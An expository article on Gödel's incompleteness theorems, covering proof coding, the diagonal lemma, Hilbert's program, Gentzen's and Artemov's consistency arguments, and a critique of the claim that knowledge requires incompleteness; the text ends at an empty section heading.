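# Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and the Claim That Knowledge Requires Incompleteness

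## The two theorems and the claim built on them

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic about what a system of axioms can prove. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published them in January 1931. They apply to any consistent system that covers a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. The first theorem is that the system neither proves nor refutes some sentence about numbers. The second is that the system cannot prove its own consistency. Most readers have taken the theorems as a limit on what mathematics can settle. Singh and Parmar (2025), in *From Liar Paradox to Incongruent Sets*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They hold that a system that settled everything would leave nothing to know, so knowledge needs incompleteness.

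Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "complete" means, and logicians use the word for three different things. The other terms are easier and come first.

### Formal systems, proofs and models

A formal system, or theory, is a set of axioms and rules of proof in a precisely defined language. Robinson arithmetic, or Q for short, is a small example. Its language has the symbol 0, a stroke for "the next number" (so 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2), the signs +, × and =, and logical words such as "not", "if", "for all" and "there is". It has seven axioms, which hold for all x and y:

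1. x′ ≠ 0
2. if x′ = y′, then x = y
3. if x ≠ 0, then x is the next number after something
4. x + 0 = x
5. x + y′ = (x + y)′
6. x × 0 = 0
7. x × y′ = (x × y) + x

Proofs follow the rules of first-order logic, in which "for all" ranges over individual objects (here numbers) and never over sets of them.

A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A proof of 1 + 1 = 2 in Q starts with axiom 5, which gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. Axiom 4 gives 0′ + 0 = 0′, and substituting this into the first equation gives 0′ + 0′ = 0″. Checking each step requires no understanding of numbers, so a machine can do it.

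A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Q is consistent, but Q with the extra axiom 1 + 1 = 3 is not, because it proves 2 = 3 while axioms 1 and 2 imply 2 ≠ 3. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence of its language.

A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, where refuting a sentence means proving its negation. Q is incomplete, and even some simple sentences are undecided in it, meaning that it neither proves nor refutes them. For example, Q proves 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on for each particular number, but the general sentence "0 + x = x for all x" is undecided.

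We can see why by looking at models of Q. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true, and whatever the theory proves is true in all its models. The standard model of arithmetic is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... with ordinary addition and multiplication. All of Q's axioms are true there, and so is 0 + x = x for every x, so Q cannot refute the general sentence. But Q also has stranger models. One consists of the ordinary numbers and two extra objects, a and b, each of which is its own successor. In it, x + a = b and x + b = a for every x, and adding an ordinary number to a or b changes nothing. With a suitable multiplication table, all seven axioms hold. Since 0 + a is b, the general sentence is false in this model, so Q cannot prove it either.

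Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the natural numbers, closes this gap. It adds the principle of induction to Q: if 0 has a property, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for every property the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but an algorithm can still tell whether a given sentence is one of them. The proof of 0 + x = x by induction takes only a couple of lines. A mathematician in the 1920s could reasonably have hoped that additions of this kind would one day close every gap.

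### What Hilbert hoped for

David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the period, had the most definite hopes. Paradoxes had turned up in set theory, and critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl were rejecting parts of classical mathematics, especially its free use of completed infinities. Hilbert wanted to end the dispute "once and for all". Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, describes the 1921 proposal as a two-pronged plan to put classical mathematics into axiomatic systems and then prove those systems consistent by "finitary" means alone.

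Finitary reasoning deals with concrete signs that a person can survey completely. For example, the strokes 11 followed by 111 make the same row as 111 followed by 11, which we can see without a theory of infinite sets. A formal proof is also a finite row of signs. So even if a system's mathematics is about infinite totalities, whether any proof in it ends in a contradiction is a finitary question, and Hilbert thought that finitary methods could answer it.

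Hilbert's program seemed to be going well in 1928. That year, Hilbert told the mathematical congress in Bologna that his collaborators Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had already established the consistency of number theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hilbert's Program*). He also assumed that Peano arithmetic was complete (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

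Gödel announced the first theorem on 7 September 1930, in a casual remark during a discussion at a conference in Königsberg. Von Neumann was in the audience and saw at once what it meant for Hilbert's program. On 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had found a remarkable consequence, the unprovability of consistency, but Gödel had already found it too and submitted his paper. This consequence did the program more damage than the first theorem did. Logicians believed that the formal system of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* could reproduce all the finitary methods then in use, so if the system could not prove its own consistency, those methods could not prove it either.

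### The theorems and their hypotheses

The first theorem, in its modern form, concerns a theory F that meets three conditions:

- F is consistent.
- An algorithm can recognise the axioms of F.
- F contains Q, or can reproduce Q in its own terms, as set theory does when it lets certain sets play the part of numbers.

Then there is a sentence in the language of F that F neither proves nor refutes. The proof builds such a sentence mechanically from a description of F.

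Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency. He also assumed that F never proves of each particular number that it lacks some property while proving that some number has it. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. The first theorem also holds for some theories weaker than Q. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) proved both theorems in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and started the first from a weaker theory called R₀. R₀ contains the particular sums and products (2 + 3 = 5 and the like), the fact that different numerals name different numbers, and for each numeral a list of the numbers below it. One of their versions assumes that the theory proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with this property", where a computer could check the property for any given number. Rosser's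 version needs only consistency.

Each of the three conditions matters. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete. If the axioms need not be recognisable, one can take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting theory is consistent, complete and contains all of Q, but no algorithm can tell which sentences are its axioms. A theory with too little arithmetic can also be complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and Thoralf Skolem did the same in 1930 for multiplication without addition.

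The second theorem also requires F to be consistent and to have recognisable axioms, but it needs somewhat more arithmetic than the first. Because numbers can code sentences and proofs, much as a computer file codes a text, there is a sentence about numbers that is true exactly if F has no proof of 0 = 1. Logicians write this sentence Con(F). If F is consistent and contains basic arithmetic with induction restricted to properties of the "there is a number such that" kind, then F does not prove Con(F). Saitou and Noguchi checked this version. A version exists for Q itself, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the theorems reports a dispute over whether the relevant sentence expresses consistency in so weak a theory.

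The second theorem also depends on its conditions. An inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, along with everything else. The theory whose axioms are all the arithmetical truths has no sentence Con(F), because no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences (a theorem usually credited to Alfred Tarski). The logician Dan Willard has studied consistent systems that do prove their own consistency but are too weak to treat multiplication as a function defined for all numbers.

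The second theorem concerns consistency in its ordinary formulation. Suppose that a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof with a smaller code number refutes that sentence. If F is consistent, this changes nothing about which sentences have proofs, but F easily proves the version of Con(F) that uses this notion. The theorem also does not rule out a convincing proof of consistency from outside F. Gerhard Gentzen gave one for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot itself justify.

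### Gaps that close and gaps that do not

Many theories are incomplete only because an axiom is missing. One example is the theory of dense orders, whose axioms are that the points lie in a line, there are at least two of them, and between any two lies a third. These axioms don't settle whether there is a leftmost point. The set of all fractions and the set of fractions from 0 to 1 inclusive both satisfy them, but only the second has a leftmost point. Adding the axiom that there is neither a leftmost nor a rightmost point makes the theory complete.

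The theories that Gödel's theorem covers behave differently. Suppose F contains Q, and we add a sentence that F leaves undecided as a new axiom. The larger theory still contains Q, and an algorithm can still recognise its axioms, so if the theory is consistent, the theorem applies again and yields another undecided sentence. The same holds if we add infinitely many axioms, as long as an algorithm can recognise them. Logicians call a theory like F essentially incomplete, which means that it and every consistent extension whose axioms an algorithm can recognise are incomplete.

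Q is nearly too weak to be essentially incomplete. In 1953 Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson showed that dropping any of its seven axioms leaves a theory with a consistent extension for which an algorithm can decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. That extension can be made complete by going through all the sentences of the language one by one and adding each unless the theory so far refutes it. An algorithm can check this at every step, so the complete theory's axioms are still recognisable. *Weak essentially undecidable theories of hereditarily finite multisets* (2026) has similar results modelled on the 1953 one. Q is not the weakest essentially incomplete theory, though, because for every such theory with recognisable axioms there is a weaker one that is also essentially incomplete.

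Gödel did not find truths that no system can prove, though essential incompleteness probably leads people to think he did. Every theory of the right kind leaves some true sentence unproved, but it does not follow that any one sentence is unprovable in every theory, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all of them. If F does not prove a sentence A, the theory F plus A proves it in one line. That proof is no reason to believe A, and here the popular reading has a little truth in it. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, but if they are consistent, some truths about whole numbers cannot be proved from them. Proving those truths would take principles that mathematicians do not at present accept as a matter of course.

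### Three meanings of "complete"

So far "complete" has described theories. In Gödel's completeness theorem, from his 1929 doctoral dissertation, it describes first-order logic, and students have long confused the two senses. The theorem is that every sentence true in all models of a first-order theory can be proved from the theory's axioms.

The completeness theorem does not conflict with the incompleteness theorems of 1931, because the rules of logic can derive everything that a set of axioms implies even when the axioms imply too little to decide every sentence. By the completeness theorem, if F does not prove A, then A is false in some model of F. So the undecided sentences of a theory are exactly those that are true in some of its models and false in others. One example is 0 + x = x in Q. Another is the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly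 if Peano arithmetic does not prove it. It is true of the ordinary numbers and false in some other model, which must contain elements beyond them.

Singh and Parmar use "complete" in yet another sense. They begin with a class of admissible models, the structures that someone still treats as possible given the axioms, observations or rules in force. Such a class is semantically complete if every sentence under consideration is true in all its members or in none. (Many textbooks use "semantic completeness" for a different property, the one Gödel established for logic in 1929.) A class with a single member is always semantically complete, since any sentence is either true or false there.

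If the admissible models are all the models of some first-order theory, the class is semantically complete exactly if the theory is complete. A smaller class can be semantically complete even if the theory is incomplete. For example, Peano arithmetic is incomplete, but the class that contains only its standard model is semantically complete. So someone who takes arithmetic to be only about the ordinary numbers already has a complete system in Singh and Parmar's sense, however many sentences the axioms leave open. Much of the argument over their claim depends on this choice of class.

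### The claim that knowledge requires incompleteness

Singh and Parmar call a sentence informative if it is true in some admissible models and false in others. By definition, a semantically complete class has no informative sentences. Singh and Parmar take knowledge to require at least informative sentences, and conclude that incompleteness is "not a limitation on knowledge" but "a necessary condition for it".

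They also hedge this more than the slogan suggests. They write that their notion of informativeness leaves out belief, justification and everything else that epistemologists associate with knowledge, and that any comparison with Gödel is a matter of "structural analogy, not technical correspondence". But in their introduction they present the result alongside Gödel's, as showing that incompleteness is necessary for knowledge itself as well as unavoidable. The hedged version is hard to dispute, but the definitions alone do not establish the version in the introduction, which needs further argument.

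Seven cases test the claim. Incompleteness first appeared in Peano arithmetic, which is also where its usual reading as a limit comes from. A world of only four facts is small enough to list every possibility, which makes the reasoning about informative sentences easy to see. The liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") is Singh and Parmar's main example, and they split it into statements that cannot all be true together. The theory of the real numbers is complete, and mathematicians keep learning things from it. The theories of groups and sets both leave some sentences undecided, apparently for quite different reasons. The set of all arithmetical truths is also complete, but no one can write down a usable list of its axioms. The last case is a person who knows arithmetic, and who therefore has the beliefs and reasons that the definition of an informative sentence leaves out.

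## Peano arithmetic: how the theorems work and how they are usually read

Gödel proved his theorems for a variant of the *Principia* system, but the argument is easier to follow in Peano arithmetic, or PA. PA is about numbers, and the proof uses numbers to represent PA's own sentences and proofs.

### Proofs as numbers

The first step is a code that turns every formula into a number. Any code will do if a machine can translate in both directions. Suppose we number the symbols, with 1 for 0, 2 for the stroke, 3 for =, 4 for + and so on. To code a string of symbols, take the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, ... in order, raise each to the number of the corresponding symbol, and multiply. The sentence 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 3, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover the sentence from 270. The codes grow quickly, and the code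 of 0′ = 0′ is 1,905,750.

A proof is a finite list of sentences, and the same method codes it. A list of three sentences with codes a, b and c has the code 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. In many versions of first-order logic, 0 = 0 is an axiom, so it is a one-line proof of itself. That proof has the code 2²⁷⁰, a number with 82 digits.

A machine can determine whether a number n codes a proof in PA of the sentence with code m. It factors n, then factors the exponents to recover the sentences. It then checks that each sentence is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and that the last one has code m. The numbers are extremely large, but the procedure always ends.

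To express such a procedure in PA, whose language has + and × but no sign for powers, Gödel needed a way to describe whole lists of numbers, such as the successive steps of a computation. He stored each list in two numbers, n and d. The entries are the remainders that n leaves on division by 1 + d, 1 + 2d, 1 + 3d and so on. For example, the pair 43 and 2 stores the list 1, 3, 1, because 43 leaves those remainders on division by 3, 5 and 7. Every finite list can be stored this way. So there is a formula of arithmetic, Proof(x, y), that is true exactly when x codes a proof in PA of the sentence with code y.

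For any two particular numbers, PA proves either this formula or its negation, since a finite calculation settles the question. This is not always so for the sentence "there is an x that codes a proof of A", written Prov(A). If A has a proof, PA proves Prov(A), because the code of the proof is an example. If A has no proof, PA proves that 0 does not code one, that 1 does not, and so on for each number, but it may not prove the general sentence that no number does.

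### The diagonal lemma and the Gödel sentence

The next step is the diagonal lemma, which states that for every property of numbers that the language of PA can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if the code of D has the property". Gödel proved only the case he needed. Rudolf Carnap was apparently the first to notice the general lemma, in 1934.

Take a formula with a gap marked by x, such as "x is even", and let n be its code. Putting n into the gap gives a sentence, whose code we can call s(n). A machine can calculate s(n) from n, so the language of PA can describe the function s. Now let P be any property that the language can express, and let b be the code of the formula "s(x) has the property P". Putting b into the gap gives the sentence D, "s(b) has the property P". Since D comes from putting b into the formula with code b, s(b) is the code of D. So D is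 true exactly if its own code has the property P, and the calculation of s(b) gives a proof of this in PA.

D contains a description of a certain number, which turns out to be D's code, so there is no vicious circle. Popular accounts paraphrase such sentences as "I have the property P", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking literally. PA proves that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, which does not show that they mean the same.

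To get the Gödel sentence G of PA, let P be the property of not being the code of a provable sentence. Then PA proves:

G if and only if not Prov(G).

Suppose PA proves G. Then some number codes a proof of G, so PA also proves Prov(G). By the equivalence, PA then proves not-G, which makes it inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

Now suppose PA proves not-G. By the equivalence, it also proves Prov(G), the sentence that some number codes a proof of G. But if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, so no number codes a proof of G, and PA proves this separately for 0, 1, 2 and every other number. Gödel's stronger assumption rules out proving that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks that property. Under that assumption, PA does not prove not-G, so G is undecided in PA.

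Rosser removed the stronger assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence R that PA proves equivalent to "for every number that codes a proof of R, some smaller number codes a proof of not-R". Suppose PA is consistent and proves R, and n codes the proof. Then no number below n codes a proof of not-R, and PA proves this by checking each one. So PA proves that R has a proof with no smaller proof of not-R. By the equivalence it then proves not-R, which contradicts its consistency.

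Suppose instead that PA proves not-R, and m codes the proof. If PA is consistent, no number up to m codes a proof of R, and PA again proves this case by case. So PA proves that any proof of R would have a code larger than m. Since m codes a proof of not-R, the condition for R holds, so PA proves R and is again inconsistent. Consistency alone is enough for Rosser because both halves of his argument need only a finite check, whereas the second half of Gödel's involved all the numbers.

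### The second theorem

The first half of Gödel's argument shows that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G. That argument is about finite lists of symbols, so the code turns it into an argument about numbers, and a simple enough one to carry out in PA. PA therefore proves "if Con(PA), then not Prov(G)". Since not-Prov(G) is equivalent to G, PA proves:

if Con(PA), then G.

If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, and by the first theorem it would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA).

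The work lies in showing that the argument really does go through in PA. Gödel only sketched this in 1931 and promised a sequel, which never appeared. Paul Bernays, Hilbert's closest collaborator, wrote out the first detailed proof for a book of 1939 that carried both their names. Martin Löb found the now standard list of what the proof needs in 1955. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives these "derivability conditions", which for PA and any sentences A and B are:

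1. If PA proves A, then PA proves Prov(A).
2. PA proves: if Prov(if A, then B), then if Prov(A), then Prov(B).
3. PA proves: if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

The second condition is that PA proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens. The third is that PA proves the first condition. This third condition can fail in Robinson arithmetic, which is one reason the second incompleteness theorem requires more arithmetic than the first.

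Given these conditions, the proof takes a few lines. PA proves "if G, then not Prov(G)". By conditions 1 and 2, PA then proves "if Prov(G), then Prov(not Prov(G))". By condition 3, it proves "if Prov(G), then Prov(Prov(G))". Together these give "if G has a proof, then PA proves a sentence and its negation", which is equivalent to "if PA is consistent, then G has no proof". Popescu and Traytel, in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, had a computer check a version of the second theorem that does not use truth or models.

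The converse is easier. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if there is even one sentence that PA does not prove, PA is consistent. PA therefore also proves "if G, then Con(PA)", which makes G and Con(PA) equivalent in PA. Although G looks artificial, leaving it open means leaving open whether the axioms of PA ever lead to a contradiction.

The second theorem also explains why Gödel's original argument needed to assume more than consistency. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives another consistent theory. This theory proves its own inconsistency and therefore refutes its own Gödel sentence, so its incompleteness follows from Rosser's argument but not from Gödel's.

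Löb's theorem came out of a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb answered that PA proves every such sentence. His 1955 paper also contains the generalisation now called Löb's theorem, that PA proves "if Prov(A), then A" only if PA proves A. Löb credited it to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin. The restriction may be surprising, since "if Prov(A), then A" means only that PA is reliable about A.

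The second theorem gives a short proof of this. Suppose PA proves "if Prov(A), then A". If we add not-A to PA as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves not-Prov(A), which means that PA does not prove A. But if PA does not prove A, adding not-A to it causes no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by the second theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding not-A to PA leads to a contradiction, PA proves A.

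### Where G is true and where it is false

People often call G "true but unprovable". The argument that it is true uses ordinary reasoning, not a special mathematical insight. G is true of the ordinary numbers exactly if no number codes a proof of G. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, so G is true. If PA were inconsistent, G would be false, so anyone who asserts G is also assuming that PA is consistent.

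There are also models of PA in which G is false. If PA does not prove G, then PA together with not-G is consistent, and by the completeness theorem it has a model. In that model some element c satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of G". This c can't be an ordinary number, because PA proves of each ordinary number that it does not code a proof of G, and whatever PA proves is true in the model. So c is larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such models nonstandard. The element c does not correspond to any actual proof, since an actual proof has finitely many lines and an ordinary number as its code.

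A nonstandard model of PA starts with 0, 1, 2, ... and then has further elements. If c is one of them, so are c + 1, c + 2 and so on, and also c − 1, c − 2 and so on. These extra elements have no smallest member, since one can always subtract 1. The model still satisfies induction, because induction in PA covers only the properties that its language can express, and "is an ordinary number" is not one of them. If it were, induction would prove that every element is ordinary, since 0 is ordinary and the successor of an ordinary number is ordinary.

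This bears on Singh and Parmar's claim. If we admit every model of PA, G is informative, because accepting it rules out the models with an extra element like c. If we admit only the ordinary numbers, the definition counts G as uninformative, even though someone can doubt G, for instance by doubting that PA is consistent, and learn something by settling that doubt.

Nonstandard models also give a proof of incompleteness that doesn't use a sentence about its own code. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented it in an Oxford lecture in 1978 but never published it. *Kripke on Gödel Incompleteness* (Isaacson 2026) sets it out. Roughly, an increasing sequence of numbers fulfils a sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that ..." if, whenever x is below one entry, there is a suitable y below the next. Kripke's sentence K is that for every x there is such a sequence with x entries, all larger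 than x, that fulfils the first x axioms of PA.

Suppose K is true in a nonstandard model of PA, and let z be an element of the model larger than every ordinary number. By K, there is a sequence with z entries that fulfils the first z axioms, and we can choose one whose last entry is as small as possible. We then keep only the elements that lie below some entry whose position in the sequence is an ordinary number. These elements, which include z, still form a model of PA, because the first z axioms include all the axioms of PA. But K is false in this smaller model. If it were true, the smaller model would contain a sequence for z with a smaller last entry than the one we chose, which is impossible. So PA does not prove K. PA does not refute K either, on a somewhat stronger assumption than consistency, because K is true of the ordinary numbers.

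### Undecided in PA, and proved elsewhere

PA neither proves nor refutes G, but stronger theories prove it. The simplest is PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom. Set theory doesn't need to assume Con(PA), because in it one can define the set of natural numbers, prove that all the axioms of PA are true there, and conclude that PA is consistent and hence that G is true. Mathematicians therefore know G about as well as they know any theorem of set theory. Each stronger theory has an undecided Gödel sentence of its own, which a still stronger theory can prove, and so on.

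Some sentences that PA leaves open might interest mathematicians for other reasons. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein described a kind of number sequence. To build one, you write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written that way. You then replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1, replace every 3 by 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an extremely long time. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, though for the one starting from 4 the number of steps has more than 100 million digits. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Paris and Leo Harrington had found a similar example in 1977, a variant of Ramsey's theorem about colourings.

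These examples are theorems with accepted proofs. PA leaves them open only because its axioms are too weak to prove them. Goodstein's theorem is probably the first example to consider when someone claims that incompleteness puts mathematical truths out of reach. It had been an accepted theorem for 38 years before anyone showed that PA could not prove it.

### The blow to Hilbert's program

The second theorem is usually read as having ended Hilbert's program. That reading depends on the claim that a system like PA contains all finitary methods, and at first Gödel did not accept claims of this kind. He wrote in the 1931 paper that his result did not contradict Hilbert's standpoint, because there might be finitary proofs that his system could not express. Bernays wrote to him in January 1931 that he too considered the matter far from settled, but von Neumann did not doubt such claims.

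According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have almost universally accepted von Neumann's view since about 1934, agreeing that PA can formalise every method that counted as finitary before Gödel. The entry also explains how PA would formalise a finitary consistency proof. Such a proof would show, for any given derivation D, that D does not end in a contradiction. PA would then prove "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", with x left unspecified. A rule of logic lets us put "for all x" in front, and the result is Con(PA).

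Since the 1970s, Michael Detlefsen has defended Hilbert's program by arguing that other formulas may have as good a claim as Con(PA) to express consistency, and that PA may prove some of them. These formulas rely on unusual definitions of proof that Hilbert would probably not have accepted. Craig Smoryński argued in 1977 that the first theorem is already fatal to the program. By the late 1920s, Hilbert expected not only consistency but also that whenever abstract mathematics proves a simple general fact about numbers, finitary reasoning can prove it too. G is a fact of this kind, since it is equivalent to the statement that no number passes a certain mechanical test. Set theory proves G, but finitary reasoning cannot if it stays within PA. Isaacson also reports an argument by Kripke that the program would have collapsed even without Gödel's theorems.

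The standard reading looks right about the program in its original form. Zach accepts it too, but credits the program with many partial successes. The best known of these is Gentzen's.

### Gentzen's consistency proof

Gentzen's 1936 proof goes beyond PA at a single point. It uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2, ... comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and later ω × 2, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one larger than every tower in the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on. Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite notation, and a machine can compute which of any two is smaller.

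Gentzen assigned such an ordinal to every proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would give an endless descent through the ordinals below ε₀. Induction up to ε₀ rules out such a descent, so PA has no proof of a contradiction. Goodstein's theorem has a similar proof. Replacing the base by ω at each stage of a Goodstein sequence gives ordinals that always get smaller, even when the numbers grow.

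The rest of Gentzen's proof is elementary, so by the second theorem PA cannot prove induction up to ε₀. But PA does prove induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀, a result of Gentzen's that Gadsby (2025) applies in a new way in *Properties of Selector Proofs*.

Gentzen called induction up to ε₀ indisputable, but people still debate whether it counts as finitary. It is also unclear whose doubts the proof should remove. Most mathematicians believe that the axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, which gives them a much shorter argument for consistency, since true axioms don't lead to contradictions. Someone who doubts PA may also doubt induction up to ε₀. Gentzen's proof had not persuaded Edward Nelson, who announced in 2011 that he had proved arithmetic inconsistent. He withdrew his proof when Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao found a fatal error, but still described the consistency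 of PA as an open problem. Gentzen's proof does replace one assumption with another of a different kind, since it needs induction only for properties that a machine can check, but over a much longer ordering.

### Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, disputes the last step of the standard argument, which puts "for all x" in front. Hilbert had described a general finitary statement as "a hypothetical judgment that comes to assert something when a numeral is given". Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, concludes that the consistency of PA is really an infinite series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on. He requires a proof of a series to have two parts, a computable function that takes each n to a PA proof of the statement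 about n, and a single PA proof that the function always works. He calls the pair a selector proof, and he found one for the consistency of PA.

Given any derivation in PA, a machine can write a PA proof that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. The language of PA has no formula that picks out all the true sentences, but for each level of complexity it has one that picks out the true sentences up to that level. The proof uses the one that covers the most complicated formula in the derivation. The axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths, so every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it is not the last line. PA also proves that this procedure never fails.

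Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's theorem and rejects only the conclusion people draw from it. He objects that the "for all x" in Con(PA) also covers the extra elements of nonstandard models, which do not code real proofs. He therefore regards Con(PA) as a stronger claim than PA's consistency. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), he argues on this basis that logicians gave up Hilbert's program too early.

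Riki Heck, a philosopher at Brown University, objected in 2019 that results of this sort are too easy to get. A modest fragment of PA proves that, for every theory T containing Robinson arithmetic and every n, T proves that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1. This holds even if T is PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything. If T is consistent, n does not code such a proof, and T proves this by calculation. Artemov replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that he himself rejected the notion Heck had criticised. Heck answered that Artemov's own proof, written out formally, proved consistency in that same sense.

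Artemov now calls selectors like the one in Heck's argument "gerrymandered", and excludes them by requiring a selector to be backed by a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. No formal test can enforce this, but he points out that defenders of the usual reading need a similar judgment to dismiss Rosser's version of consistency. That is a fair reply, though it means that his case depends very little on the formal result. Gadsby, who takes no side on Artemov's reading, considers properties that a machine can check number by number. For these, PA has a selector proof exactly if PA proves "if PA is consistent, then every number has the property". When the property is not coding a proof of 0 = 1, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent".

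A discussant raised a more basic objection when Artemov presented the argument at the Steklov Institute in Moscow (*Representing and proving the consistency of PA in PA*, 2025). PA proves that, for each n, there is a PA proof that n does not code a contradiction. To conclude that n does not code a contradiction, we have to trust PA's proofs. For statements of this simple kind, the general assumption that PA's proofs are trustworthy is equivalent to Con(PA). Artemov answers that the step does go through in PA for any particular n. This is correct, but it does not supply the general step, and if PA is consistent it proves each of these statements anyway, without a selector.

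The complaint about nonstandard elements is not much stronger, because it applies to every general sentence of arithmetic. The words "for all x" in "0 + x = x for all x" also cover the extra elements, and nobody concludes that the sentence misstates a fact about ordinary numbers. Read as a sentence about ordinary numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly if PA is consistent. PA has a selector proof of Goodstein's theorem, as it does of its own consistency, although Kirby and Paris showed that PA has no ordinary proof of the theorem. The natural description is that PA proves every instance of the theorem but not the theorem itself, and the same description fits consistency.

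Grobner, who extended selector proofs to set theory and many other theories, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks that selector proofs do not challenge the second theorem, and that they show a middle level between checking cases one at a time and proving Con(PA). Selector proofs also achieve much less than Hilbert wanted. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus Con(PA). By Gadsby's criterion, such a proof would require PA to prove "if PA is consistent, then so is PA plus Con(PA)". PA plus Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So even on Artemov's terms, PA cannot establish the consistency of set theory, as he acknowledges.

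## A world of four facts: why a complete description leaves nothing to learn

Peano arithmetic has infinitely many models, and most of them are hard to picture. The inference that nothing informative can be added to a complete description doesn't depend on that complexity, so we can check it in a world small enough to list. Suppose a house has four lamps, A, B, C and D. Each is on or off independently of the others, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible worlds, one for each combination.

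The language for this world has four basic sentences, "A is on" and so on. We can combine them with "not", "and", "or" and "if". Every set of worlds has a sentence that is true in exactly those worlds. If we count sentences that are true in the same worlds as the same sentence, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sentences.

### Informative sentences

In this example, the admissible models of Singh and Parmar can be any non-empty set of worlds. They call the set of admissible worlds where a sentence is true its truth set, and a sentence is informative if its truth set includes some admissible worlds but not all of them. With all 16 worlds admissible, "A is on" is informative because it is true in eight of them. "A is on or A is off" is true in all 16 and "A is on and A is off" is true in none, so neither is informative. The other 65,534 sentences are all informative, including many false ones. If A is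 off, for example, "A is on" is still informative, because the definition depends on which worlds are admissible, not on which one is actual.

Whether a class of worlds is semantically complete depends on which sentences are considered. Suppose an observer has seen that A, B and C are on but has not yet looked at D. Two worlds are still admissible. The class of these two worlds is semantically complete over the sentences about A, B and C, but not over the full language, because "D is on" is true in one world and false in the other. When the observer looks at D, only one world is left, and the class is semantically complete over the full language.

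The central proof is short. If a class is semantically complete over a set of sentences, each sentence is true in every member of the class or in none. An informative sentence is true in some members but not all, so the set contains no informative sentences.

This follows from the two definitions alone, and so does the converse, that if no sentence in the stock is informative, the class is semantically complete over it. The two phrases therefore describe the same condition. Singh and Parmar mark their proof "by definition", call the result an observation, and say that their substantive results begin with the quantitative bounds later in the paper.

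The paper leaves out belief and justification, so its title for the result, "Knowledge Requires Semantic Incompleteness", is safest to read with "informative sentences" in place of "knowledge". It first limits the comparison with Gödel to an analogy, but later compares its work with both Gödel's theorem and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and calls the relationship "not an analogy but a structural similarity". The similarity is slight. Hilbert had good reason to expect that arithmetic was complete, and Gödel needed the coding of proofs and the diagonal lemma to show that it was not. By contrast, nobody could have expected a semantically complete class to contain an informative sentence.

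### From worlds to theories

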